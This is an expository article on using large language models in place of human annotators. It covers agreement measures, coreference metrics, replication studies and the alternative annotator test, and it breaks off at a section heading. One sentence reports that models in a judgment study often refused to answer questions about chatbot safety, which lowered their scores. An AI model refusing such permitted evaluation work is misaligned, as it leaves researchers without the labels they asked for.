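# Large language models as annotators in place of people: agreement with human labels and errors on coreference, event and other structured tasks

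## Annotation tasks and how agreement is measured

Annotation means labeling texts, marking stretches of them or linking parts of them according to written rules. Political scientists annotate news reports to count protests and attacks. Medical researchers annotate abstracts so that software can learn to find treatments and outcomes in them. Until recently, people did most of this work by hand, which took time and money. Researchers increasingly give it to large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can follow instructions in ordinary language. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared people with six models (Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) and found that the models cost a fraction as much per annotation.

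Judging whether the models' labels are good enough is harder, because for most tasks the only answer key is a set of labels that people have given. Studies of model annotation therefore measure how far one annotator agrees with another. The many ways of measuring agreement can give very different numbers on the same data.

### Codebooks, reference labels and annotators

The written rules for annotation are called the codebook or annotation guidelines. They include the labels, their definitions and rulings on difficult cases. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) describes how projects usually develop them. Researchers write a draft, have several people annotate the same sample with it, and use their disagreements to revise the draft. They repeat this until agreement is high enough, then begin full-scale annotation, often with only one person per text. The annotators testing the draft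 must follow the written rules without consulting each other, because agreement reached through discussion doesn't show that the rules are clear.

Codebooks for what looks like the same task can differ a good deal. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) compares datasets in which people marked the expressions that refer to the same thing. The early ACE series covered only people, organisations, facilities and places, while the later OntoNotes series covered nearly any noun phrase and some verbs. A link can therefore be right under one codebook and wrong or missing under another.

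Inter-annotator agreement is how often annotators give the same answer, usually corrected for chance. High agreement is evidence that other people using the same codebook would produce much the same labels, which makes the labels reliable but does not prove them correct. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two observers of an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Two runs of one language model can also agree almost perfectly and make the same mistakes.

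Researchers score an annotator against reference labels, which they treat as correct and often call the "gold standard". Typically, two or more people annotate the same text, and their disagreements are then settled by a senior annotator, by discussion among the annotators, or by a program that takes the majority vote. This step is called adjudication. In a close case, the rejected label may also have been defensible, but an annotator who later gives it will be marked wrong.

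The annotators' expertise and training also matter. Experts already know the subject and have sometimes written the codebook. Trained annotators learn the codebook, then practise with feedback before the real work begins. Crowdworkers do short tasks online, usually with little training. Among the datasets in Porada's survey, experts annotated ARRAU and LitBank, trained university students annotated PreCo, and players of online games annotated Phrase Detectives.

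Experts tend to agree with each other more than ordinary annotators do. Artstein and Poesio report that ordinary annotators who chose dictionary senses for verbs agreed on about 70% of them, while professional lexicographers reached around 95.5% in a similar task. The lexicographers used arbitration, which inflates their figure, so the gap does not reflect skill alone. Artstein and Poesio also warn that experts who have worked together for years may agree because they know what the study is for, and outsiders could not reproduce that agreement from the codebook. In *A Corpus with Multi-Level Annotations of Patients, Interventions and Outcomes* (2018), even well-trained medical experts did not fully agree when marking passages in abstracts, and individual crowdworkers matched the crowd's combined labels poorly.

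The meaning of an agreement score depends heavily on how a project selects its crowdworkers. Aralikatte and Søgaard (2019), in *Model-based annotation of coreference*, made every fifth document a test with known answers and let workers continue only if they matched more than 90% of those answers. Kasner and colleagues chose theirs with a qualification task. Comparing GPT-4 with trained annotators therefore measures something different from comparing it with unscreened crowdworkers.

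### From a single label to a structure

In the simplest tasks each text gets one label from a fixed list, while in a structured task the output is a set of connected parts. *How Good is the Model in Model-in-the-loop Event Coreference Resolution Annotation?* (Ahmed, Nath and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from news about the television series Doctor Who. In one report, a 55-year-old star will *replace* Matt Smith. In a report from several years earlier, Smith is *replacing* David Tennant. In a third, Peter Capaldi *takes over* Doctor Who and has *stepped into* Smith's shoes.

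In a single-label task, an annotator might decide whether each report is about a change of actor. The answer is yes for all three reports, and few people would get it wrong.

The structured version takes more steps. The annotator first marks the event mentions. A mention is a span (a stretch of text with a start and an end) that refers to a person, thing or event. Here the mentions are the four verb phrases in italics, m1 (*replace*), m2 (*replacing*), m3 (*takes over*) and m4 (*stepped into*). The annotator then marks each event's arguments, which are its participants and attributes. For m1, the incoming actor is the 55-year-old star and the outgoing one is Smith; for m2, the incoming actor is Smith and the outgoing one is Tennant. Finally, the annotator looks for coreference, where mentions refer to the same thing or event. The 55-year-old star is Capaldi, so m1 and m3 refer to the same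 event and the annotator links them. Because m1 and m3 are in different documents, this is cross-document event coreference. All the mentions of one event form a cluster, and the correct clusters are {m1, m3, m4} and {m2}.

Wording is a poor guide to whether two mentions corefer. The first two mentions are forms of the same verb but refer to different events, while m1 and m3 refer to the same event but have no word in common. Coreference depends on the events' arguments, so an annotator who gets Smith's role wrong will probably get the link wrong too. ECB+, an English news collection that researchers often use to test event coreference, includes this difficulty by design. *Cross-document Coreference Resolution over Predicted Mentions* (2021) explains that each topic contains reports of two separate events of one type, such as Tara Reid and Lindsay Lohan each checking into rehab.

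The decisions also constrain one another because coreference is transitive. If m1 and m3 refer to the same event, and m3 and m4 do too, then so do m1 and m4. One mistaken link can therefore lead to others. Four mentions form six pairs, and six independent yes-or-no answers could combine in 64 ways, but only 15 of those combinations describe a possible set of clusters.

Annotators can also interpret a text the same way but record it differently. In a dialogue about trains that Artstein and Poesio studied, some people linked the word "it" to the phrase "engine E2", and others linked it to an earlier "it" that they had already linked to engine E2. Aralikatte and Søgaard saw something similar when crowdworkers linked pronouns in Wikipedia passages. Pairs of workers matched exactly at a rate of 0.50 when they could choose any span as the antecedent and 0.70 when they chose from a list of the people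 and things in the passage, so some of the apparent disagreement about meaning came from the answer format.

### Agreement on single labels

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. Both label the same 20 as statements and the same 50 as requests, so they agree on 70%.

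Part of that is luck. Two people who guess between two equally likely labels will agree half the time, and with three labels a third of the time, so percentages from different tasks are not comparable. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is calculated from how often each annotator used each label. One annotator labeled 30% of the utterances as statements and the other labeled 40%. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 of the items. With observed agreement of 0.70, kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance.

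Fleiss' kappa handles more than two annotators. For each item, it takes the share of annotator pairs who agree. If two out of three people say "statement", one pair in three agrees and the item contributes one third. To get expected agreement, it pools everyone's labels and sums the squared proportions of each label. Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own label proportions instead, so the two statistics differ slightly, and Artstein asks writers to state which "kappa" they mean. In the example, the pooled calculation gives 0.34 instead of 0.35, and the difference is usually about that small.

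Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha assigns each pair of labels a distance, which is zero when they are identical. A researcher can make some confusions count half as much as others, and alpha can be computed even when some labels are missing. If all differences count equally, it is nearly the same as Fleiss' kappa. Alpha's value depends on the distances the researcher chooses.

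Many computational linguists treat agreement values above 0.8 as reliable and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as good enough for tentative conclusions. After reviewing a decade of practice, Artstein and Poesio call deciding how much agreement is enough "little more than a black art".

Crowdsourcing projects often report worker agreement with aggregate, or WAWA. *TORQUE* (2020), a reading-comprehension dataset about the order of events, calculates it by comparing each worker's answers with the majority answer, then averaging over workers and questions. WAWA is about 94% for its event annotations. *RuCoLA* (2022), a collection of Russian sentences with judgements of their acceptability, reports values mostly above 0.8, which it treats as strong agreement. The values are lower on average for non-experts than for experts.

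WAWA may overstate agreement, because each worker's own vote counts toward the majority and the measure doesn't correct for chance. Three people who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins would agree with their majority 75% of the time on average. Artstein and Poesio list agreement with the majority among the measures computational linguists used before adopting kappa.

A crowdsourcing project may have over a hundred workers who each label a few texts. Any two workers then have few texts in common, and a kappa calculated from so little overlap is hard to interpret. To get around this, *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) divided the workers into two groups, used a program to estimate the best label from each group, and calculated Cohen's kappa between the two sets of estimates. With five workers, kappa was 0.58.

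When one side supplies the reference labels, researchers more often use precision and recall. Precision is the share of an annotator's answers that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the annotator found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014) shows the trade-off between precision and recall. Fifteen crowdworkers marked the diseases in each abstract, and the researchers varied how many votes a marked span needed to be accepted.

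| Votes needed, out of 15 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 15 | 0.98 | 0.27 |

F1 peaked at 0.87, with six votes. Only the rule for combining the workers' marks changed, so a crowdworker recall of 0.88 depends on the voting rule as well as on the workers.

### Agreement on spans

Kappa requires a fixed list of items that every annotator has labelled, because observed and expected agreement are both proportions of that list. Span annotation has no such list, since one annotator may mark three spans and another five, with different boundaries, and nobody can count the spans that both left unmarked.

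One way to measure agreement on spans is to treat every word as a unit, but raw agreement can then be misleadingly high. Artstein gives an example from genetics in which about 200 of more than 19,000 words belonged to passages on the renaming of genes. Two annotators who each marked 200 words, with no overlap, would still agree on 98% of the text. Kappa would show the disagreement by falling just below zero. But it would still count one long span as many separate decisions, even though annotators don't decide on each word separately.

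Kasner and colleagues used a version of F1 that gives credit for partial overlap. Precision is the fraction of each marked span's characters that the matching reference span covers, averaged over the marked spans. Recall is calculated the same way, with the marked and reference spans swapped. Suppose the reference span is "takes over Doctor Who", which is 21 characters including spaces, and an annotator marks only "takes over", which is 10. Precision is 1, recall is 10/21, and F1 is 0.65. Exact matching would give zero. The "hard" variant also requires the labels on the two spans to match, while the "soft" variant ignores them. A soft score much higher than the hard score means that annotators mark the same text but label it differently.

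Overlap scores don't correct for chance, and they give no credit for spans that are close but don't overlap. The gamma score is meant to fix both problems. It finds the best pairing of the two annotators' spans, measures how far the paired spans differ in position and label, and compares the result with what chance would produce. Perfect alignment scores 1, and there is no lower limit. Gamma is undefined when either annotator marks nothing, which is a problem in error annotation because a flawless text should have no marks. In these cases, Kasner and colleagues calculate a separate score, 1 / (1 + n), where n is the number of spans the other annotator marked.

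People generally agree on roughly where a span lies but disagree about its edges. In one of Artstein and Poesio's experiments, annotators marked the passage that a word such as "that" referred to. In one case, nine out of ten ended the passage at the same word, but they began it at four different words. Alpha for the whole experiment varied widely with the distance function used to calculate it, so an alpha for spans means very little unless its distance function is reported with it. Comparing the sets of words gave 0.45 to 0.55. Comparing positions within the whole dialogue gave 0.998 or more, because every annotator had marked something close by. Comparing positions relative to the word "that" gave 0.167 for the beginnings and 0.122 for the ends.

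### Agreement on clusters: the four-mention example

Suppose an annotator reads the Doctor Who reports and puts m4 in the wrong cluster. The reference clusters are {m1, m3, m4} and {m2}, but the annotator gives {m1, m3} and {m2, m4}.

Agreement can first be measured over pairs of mentions. The reference has three coreferent pairs (m1–m3, m1–m4 and m3–m4) and the annotator has two (m1–m3 and m2–m4). They agree on three of the six possible pairs: m1–m3 is coreferent, and m1–m2 and m2–m3 are not. Half the pairs are coreferent in the reference and a third are in the annotator's labels, so expected agreement is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 0.5. Observed agreement is also 0.5, so kappa is 0. All three disagreements come from misplacing m4, which removed two correct links and added a false one.

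Coreference researchers mostly use other measures. *Scoring Coreference Partitions of Predicted Mentions* (Pradhan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) gives the formulas.

MUC counts the minimum number of links needed to connect the mentions in each cluster. The reference cluster of three needs two links and the annotator has one of them, so recall is 0.5. The annotator's two clusters need one link each and only one of those links is correct, so precision is also 0.5.

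B-cubed computes precision and recall for each mention, then averages them. For m1 and m3, precision is 1 because everything in the annotator's cluster belongs there, and recall is 2/3 because the cluster contains two of the three mentions in the reference cluster. For m4, precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/3. For m2, precision is 1/2 and recall is 1. Average precision is 0.75 and average recall is 0.67, giving an F1 of about 0.71.

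CEAF pairs each reference cluster with at most one of the annotator's clusters. In its most common version, the similarity of two clusters is twice the number of mentions they share divided by the sum of their sizes. The two pairs here have similarities of 4/5 and 2/3, and the CEAF score is their average, 0.73. The CoNLL score is the mean of the MUC, B-cubed and CEAF F1 scores, which is 0.65 here.

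A more cautious annotator might have left m4 in its own cluster. That answer also misses two links, but it adds no false links.

| Measure | m4 placed with m2 | m4 left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement on pairs | 50% | 67% |
| Cohen's kappa on pairs | 0 | 0.33 |
| F1 on coreferent pairs | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| MUC | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B-cubed | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| CEAF | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| CoNLL score | 0.65 | 0.73 |

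Most of the measures score the cautious answer higher, but CEAF scores the false link very slightly higher. How serious the error is depends on what the labels are for. The annotator who misplaced m4 still gives the correct number of events, two, while the cautious one gives three. But if the labels are used to measure how much coverage each event received, the misplaced m4 gives each event two mentions, where the reference has three and one.

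The metrics can behave even more oddly on larger datasets. In *Which Coreference Evaluation Metric Do You Trust?*, Moosavi and Strube (2016) put every reference mention in a standard English test set into one cluster. MUC gave this useless output an F1 of 87.9, against 72.6 for the best system at the time. Adding 1,350 false clusters of two mentions each to that system's output raised its B-cubed score from 60.5 to 62.2, because B-cubed gives credit for including a mention even in the wrong cluster. They argue that averaging three unreliable scores does not produce a reliable one. Their proposed measure, LEA, scores each cluster by the share of its links that the annotator found and gives larger clusters more weight. In the four-mention example, LEA gives 0.33 when m4 is grouped with m2 and 0.60 when m4 is left alone. Porada notes that the CoNLL score is still the standard.

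### When links are rare

Half of the reference pairs in the Doctor Who example are coreferent, but the share in real collections is much smaller. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n mentions, so the number of pairs grows with the square of n, and most pairs join unrelated mentions. Ahmed and colleagues report 1,780 event mentions in the ECB+ test set, with about 5,000 coreferent pairs among 100,000, or about 5%. (An appendix to the same paper gives 6,500 among 180,000, or 3.6%.) Annotators have to check many candidates for each link, so some annotation tools rank the likely ones first.

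On these figures, an annotator who always answers "not coreferent" is right about 95% of the time but has zero recall. Kappa is also zero, because the agreement expected by chance is about 95% too.

Another annotator marks 5,000 pairs as coreferent, of which 2,500 are correct. This annotator misses 2,500 links and adds 2,500 incorrect ones, so percentage agreement is again 95%. Kappa is 0.47, and F1 on the coreferent pairs is 0.50. These two scores are close because, as Artstein and Poesio show, when one label is rare and two annotators use it equally often, kappa is roughly the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other also gave. They consider this appropriate, since the ability to agree on the rare label is what needs testing.

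The percentage also depends on which pairs the researchers count. The ECB+ figures cover only pairs of mentions within the same topic. Counting every pair among the 1,780 mentions would give nearly 1.6 million, and an annotator who always says no would be right more than 99.5% of the time. The share of coreferent pairs also varies between datasets. Ahmed, Nath and colleagues (2023), in a companion paper, *2\*n is better than n^2*, put it at 5 to 10% in any dataset, but the appendix with the ECB+ counts gives about 20% for the test set of the Gun Violence Corpus, a collection of news about shootings. An accuracy of 90% on pairs would be worse than always saying no on ECB+, but about 10 percentage points better on the Gun Violence Corpus test set.

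The cluster measures only partly avoid the problem. An annotator who never finds a link leaves all 1,780 mentions in separate clusters. The MUC score is then zero, but B-cubed precision is perfect because no mention is wrongly grouped with another. B-cubed recall is 805/1,780 because the reference has 805 clusters, which gives an F1 of 0.62.

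## Replications in which models and people label the same texts

The case for replacing people with models is strongest when each text gets one label from a short list. Every annotator then answers the same questions, so researchers can calculate kappa or alpha for any pair of annotators, human or model. Most of the evidence comes from replications, in which people and models label the same texts with the same codebook.

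### Early comparisons with crowdworkers and students

In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli compared GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, with crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Both labelled tweets and news articles for relevance, topic, stance and framing, and trained research assistants supplied the reference labels. According to the summary in *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, 2025), the model was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowdworkers and cost $0.003 per annotation, roughly a thirtieth of their price.

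These crowdworkers agreed with each other on only 56% of the labels, so they were easy to outperform. The trained assistants agreed with each other on 79%. The model's figure of 91 to 97% measures only agreement between repeated runs of the same model.

Bermejo and colleagues compared models with stronger human annotators on harder texts. They paid students at a Spanish university to read 210 full-length news articles about municipal finances and to list the municipalities mentioned, decide whether the article criticised a municipality's performance, and identify who was criticising whom. Experts had already agreed on reference labels through discussion. The study tested two models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo) and two from Anthropic (Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). All four matched the experts' labels better than the students did on every measure, and the models did better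 on the long, difficult articles than the students did on the short, easy ones. The newer models did best, though all four are now old.

### Fourteen political science studies

Both comparisons treated one set of human labels as correct, so every disagreement counted against the model. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, instead asked whether models agree with people as much as people agree with each other. They took 14 published political science studies, chose one concept from each (moral rhetoric, for example, or gun control) and drew 100 texts at random from each study's original collection. Annotators answered yes or no to whether each text expressed the concept.

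The thirteen models tested ranged from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026) and included Claude Opus 4.6 and several small models that anyone can download. The human coders were the paper's three authors, all doctoral students trained in political science. They worked separately, without practice rounds or discussion, because either would have given them information the models lacked.

The three agreed much more on some concepts than on others. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning in messages from an election experiment, but −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches, which is no better than chance. Nakamura and colleagues therefore divided the studies into seven with an alpha above 0.4 and seven below.

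| | Higher-reliability studies | Lower-reliability studies |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha between people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between models and people, without Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models' agreement with one person when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models' agreement with one person when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Disagreement among models when people are unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
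| Disagreement among models when people are split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

Apart from Mistral 7B, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. In the lower-reliability studies they all did at least slightly better. This could happen if the people made more careless mistakes than the models, because replacing one of two people with a more careful model would remove some of the mistakes that lower agreement.

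Some of the alphas are low more because the labels are rare than because coders were confused. For "commercial issues", pairs of coders agreed on 90% of the texts, but alpha was only 0.37 because few texts had that label. With 100 texts, changing a single label can change such an alpha a lot, so small differences between models on these rare labels mean little.

The lower half of the table shows that some texts are harder for both people and models. Models agreed with the third person less often on texts where the other two people disagreed than on texts where they agreed, by 23 percentage points in the higher-reliability studies and 16 in the others. If annotators made mistakes at random, equally often on every text, disagreement between two people would not affect how often a model matched the third.

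Disagreement among the models followed the same pattern. Nakamura and colleagues measured it as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes. The result is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. On the texts that divided people, the models were on average about as divided as in an 11-to-2 vote, which gives 0.26. They were much less divided on the undisputed texts. Still, most of the models gave the same answer on many texts that people disputed, so agreement among models does not reliably show that a text is clear.

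Five political scientists who work on the relevant topics labelled texts from two of the studies. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, but only 60% on the texts where the models agreed least.

A text can be hard to label because its meaning is unclear or because the codebook doesn't settle the case. To test how much the codebook mattered, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote it for one study, in which coders looked for references to an adversary's domestic politics in advice given to US leaders during Cold War crises. The new version had clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. When the three coders relabelled the same texts, their agreement (alpha) rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several models reached alphas of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse than before, possibly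 because the longer instructions were too complex for them.

This was a single study. The coders had written the new rules themselves and had seen the texts before, which probably helped them agree. That can't explain why most of the recent models also moved closer to the human labels, since the models had only the written codebook.

The project also had 165 crowdworkers each label 20 texts from one study. The models had agreed most on half of these texts and least on the other half. The crowdworkers disagreed more on the texts that divided the models or the coders, and they agreed with the coders less than the models did. Gilardi's ranking of models above crowdworkers therefore holds in a design that doesn't treat human labels as correct.

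The human standard in this study was modest, however. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more, and that their results don't show how models compare with trained experts. The codebooks may also have favoured the models. Most of the original studies had not published their codebooks, so the researchers reconstructed them from the articles. They used a template based on research into prompting, and GPT-5.5, one of the models being tested, helped fill it in.

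They addressed part of this concern with three further datasets that had detailed codebooks and labels from the original researchers. One of these, on political violence in Pakistan, has 12 categories instead of two. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had alphas of 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, while the three coders averaged 0.46. On the other two datasets, the best models agreed with the original coders about as well as those coders agreed with each other, but weaker models did not always do so.

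### Subjective categories and expert judgments

Agreement with human annotators is weak evidence that a model labels well when the annotators themselves are unreliable. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) studied evaluative language in TED talks using Appraisal theory, a linguistic account of how speakers express attitudes. Annotators decided whether each sentence was evaluative and, if so, whether it expressed a feeling (Affect), assessed a person's behaviour or character (Judgement) or assessed a thing (Appreciation). A sentence could have more than one of these labels.

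Twenty-four linguistics students learned the scheme over a semester, and two of them labelled each talk. A senior researcher's labels for 440 sentences served as the reference. The models were Qwen3-30B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, so the results don't show what the strongest current models can do. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, averaged over the subject areas of the talks.

| | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
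|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Qwen with the senior researcher | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama with the senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral with the senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

On the three attitude categories, the models agreed with the senior researcher more than the students did (0.33 versus 0.20), but both figures are low. Imamovic and colleagues concluded that neither the human nor the model labels were reliable enough to train a classifier.

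Many of the students' disagreements came from the scheme. For the sentence "I think it's been a weird 100 years", one student chose Appreciation, because the speaker is assessing a period of time, and another chose Judgement, because "weird" often describes behaviour. Long sentences could contain two evaluations, and students sometimes labelled different ones. None of the annotators was a native speaker of English, and the students did not discuss their disagreements after labelling. The reference labels came from one person, so the models' scores partly measure how closely they matched her reading.

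*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on 20 datasets of human judgments about language, including grammaticality, toxicity and the quality of summaries and translations. GPT-4o, the best overall, had an average kappa of 0.28 with people on tasks with fixed categories. On tasks with graded scores, such as rating fluency from 1 to 5, the average correlation between its ranking and the human ranking was 0.50, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Results varied widely between datasets. On one that asks whether an article supports each sentence of its summary, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.72, close to the 0.74 between individual people and the combined human judgment. On one about the safety of chatbot conversations, its kappa was −0.24. Models often refused to answer questions about safety, and the researchers replaced refusals with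 random answers, which lowered some of these scores.

For graded judgments, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria, but they call this speculative. The expert and non-expert scores came largely from different datasets, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. The models date from 2024, so their scores are out of date. The choice of human annotators remains a problem for newer studies, because a model that agrees well with crowdworkers or students may agree less well with the experts whose judgment the researcher wants.

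### The alternative annotator test

Because results vary this much, researchers need to check a model on their own task, and they need a rule for deciding whether it is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes one. At least three people and the model label the same sample, typically 50 to 100 texts. The test then checks whether the model agrees with the people about as well as they agree with each other.

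1. Remove one person, say Ann, and treat the remaining people as the comparison group.
2. For each text, calculate the share of the group that gave the same label as the model, and the share that gave the same label as Ann.
3. Count how often the model's share was at least as high as Ann's, and how often Ann's was at least as high as the model's. A tie counts for both.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the model's rate is significantly higher than Ann's rate minus a margin. Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
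5. Repeat this for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose Ann, Ben and the model label a text "yes" and Cem labels it "no". With Ann removed, Ben and Cem disagree, so Ann and the model each match one of them and tie. With Cem removed, the model matches both Ann and Ben while Cem matches neither, so the model scores higher.

The margin accounts for models being cheaper than people, and it is larger for experts because they cost the most. A model can therefore pass while being slightly worse than the people it would replace. If the model did at least as well as Ann on 80% of the texts, and Ann did at least as well as the model on 88%, the gap of 8 percentage points would be within even the smallest margin. The model would beat her if the sample were large enough for the result to be significant.

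Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The overall result could obscure large differences within a task. On images of skin lesions, the models that could process images passed on questions about colour but struggled with those about asymmetry and irregular borders.

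Low agreement among the people weakens the test. When the comparison group is inconsistent, whether the model or the removed person matches it better is largely luck. This makes the differences noisy, so the t-test is less likely to reach significance and a good model may fail.

A bad model can also pass when the annotators are poor, especially when there are many labels. In an extreme case, three people and a model all choose at random among 12 labels. The model and the removed person usually match neither of the other two people, so they tie on about 73% of the texts and win equally often on the rest. The average difference between them is zero, and the model would usually pass with 100 texts and a margin of 0.2. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well the people agreed, and to use more texts and a margin of 0.1 or less when agreement is low.

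Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a version, *AltRA-Test*, that works when different people label different texts. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each text, replaces one with the model's label, and compares alpha before and after the replacement. By default, a model passes if the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. In simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2.

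The test covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. Models could fail even where people agreed closely. On a dataset about loneliness, human alpha was 0.90, but replacing one person with a model lowered it to 0.61 at best. Even for models from 2026, passing on one single-label task is weak evidence that a model will pass on another.

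### Equal agreement with different errors

These tests and replications all use agreement to decide whether a model can replace a person, but two annotators with the same agreement score can make very different kinds of mistakes.

In an invented task, half the texts should be labelled "yes" and half "no". Each person mislabels 20% of the texts, at random and independently of the others. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A model also mislabels 20% of the texts, but always the same ones, perhaps because they are sarcastic. It too agrees with each person 68% of the time. If its errors are balanced between "yes" and "no", kappa is 0.36 in both cases.

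When researchers collect several labels per text, a majority vote among three people is right on about 90% of the texts, and among five people on about 94%, because their random mistakes tend to cancel out. Five runs of the model all give the same answers, so their majority vote is still right on 80%.

Replacing just one of three people with the model would not reveal the problem. The majority vote would still be right on 90% of the texts, and with enough texts the model would pass the alternative annotator test. But the mistakes would be distributed differently, with the panel wrong on 36% of the texts that the model always mislabels and on 4% of the others. The simulations by Calderon and colleagues do not cover this situation because they generate the model's errors at random.

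If researchers use the labels to compare two newspapers, random errors at this rate shrink the measured difference to 60% of its true size. If a model mislabels one newspaper's texts because of their style, the errors could produce a difference where none exists or reverse a real one.

Models make systematic errors. In the Appraisal study, all three models labelled too many sentences as Affect. They matched the senior researcher on 84 to 90% of the sentences she had labelled Affect, but on only 16 to 22% of those she had labelled Judgement, many of which they labelled Affect. A vote among the three models would probably keep much of this bias because they share it. In Omar and colleagues' study of chatbot safety ratings, four models passed against the full pool of raters, but three of them failed against the Latinx raters alone.

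The invented model's errors fall as often on easy texts as on hard ones, which probably makes it worse than a typical model in that respect. Nakamura and colleagues found that disagreements between models and people are concentrated in texts that people also dispute. Even so, in the higher-reliability studies the models differed from the third person on 11% of the texts where the other two people agreed. In some of these cases, it was the third person who disagreed with the other two. A researcher should look for systematic errors in the rest.

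In the example, each person agrees with another person 68% of the time but with the correct label 80% of the time, so a score against adjudicated labels will tend to be higher than a score against another individual. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used models to extract details of annotation procedures from research papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's alpha was 0.606 with adjudicated labels, while the alpha between individual people was 0.585. Those two figures alone don't show that the model equalled a person, but a separate comparison with the individual annotators supported that conclusion. The study also found that papers often leave out how annotators were trained and how well they agreed, which makes claims of human-level annotation hard to assess.

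Defenders of model annotation can reply that human labels can also be wrong. In the invented example, people's errors are random, but people who share a background or misunderstand the codebook in the same way will make the same mistakes, and a majority vote will preserve them. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and models may agree because they have similar biases. The tests can't detect such errors because human labels are their only point of comparison.

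Nakamura and colleagues argue that when a model and a person disagree, either may be wrong, or the text and codebook may allow both answers. They see little reason to prefer careful human coders to models on quality alone. They suggest sending the texts on which models disagree to people and reporting results as a range that allows for ambiguity. If a text has two defensible readings, a model that always gives the same one isn't making an error, but its consistency will hide the other reading.

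This is a good argument against treating every departure from a human label as a mistake, but neither it nor equal agreement can show that the model's label is right. Showing that requires evidence from outside the human labels being compared. Omar and colleagues had such evidence for one dataset, a set of photographs with established labels for what each one shows. The average person was 94% accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed their test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Concepts such as moral rhetoric have no established labels. The closest substitute is a set of texts on which experts agree after working independently with a clear codebook. A model that repeatedly gets one type of those texts wrong is a poor replacement for a human annotator, even if its overall agreement equals a person's.

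## Controlled comparisons on coreference

In the replications, annotators could label each text separately. But coreference annotation can require hundreds of linked decisions in one document, so it is hard to tell from an overall score which decisions were wrong. Three studies avoid this problem by marking the mentions in advance and asking one question at a time: whether two event mentions refer to the same event, whether "they" refers to one person or several, and which of two people "he" or "she" refers to. All three compare models with people on the same items.

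These comparisons leave out the work of finding mentions and building clusters over whole documents. On that work, language models with extra training on the task now trail the best specialised system by less than three points, according to *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2026).

### Trained annotators, crowdworkers and GPT-4 on pairs of events

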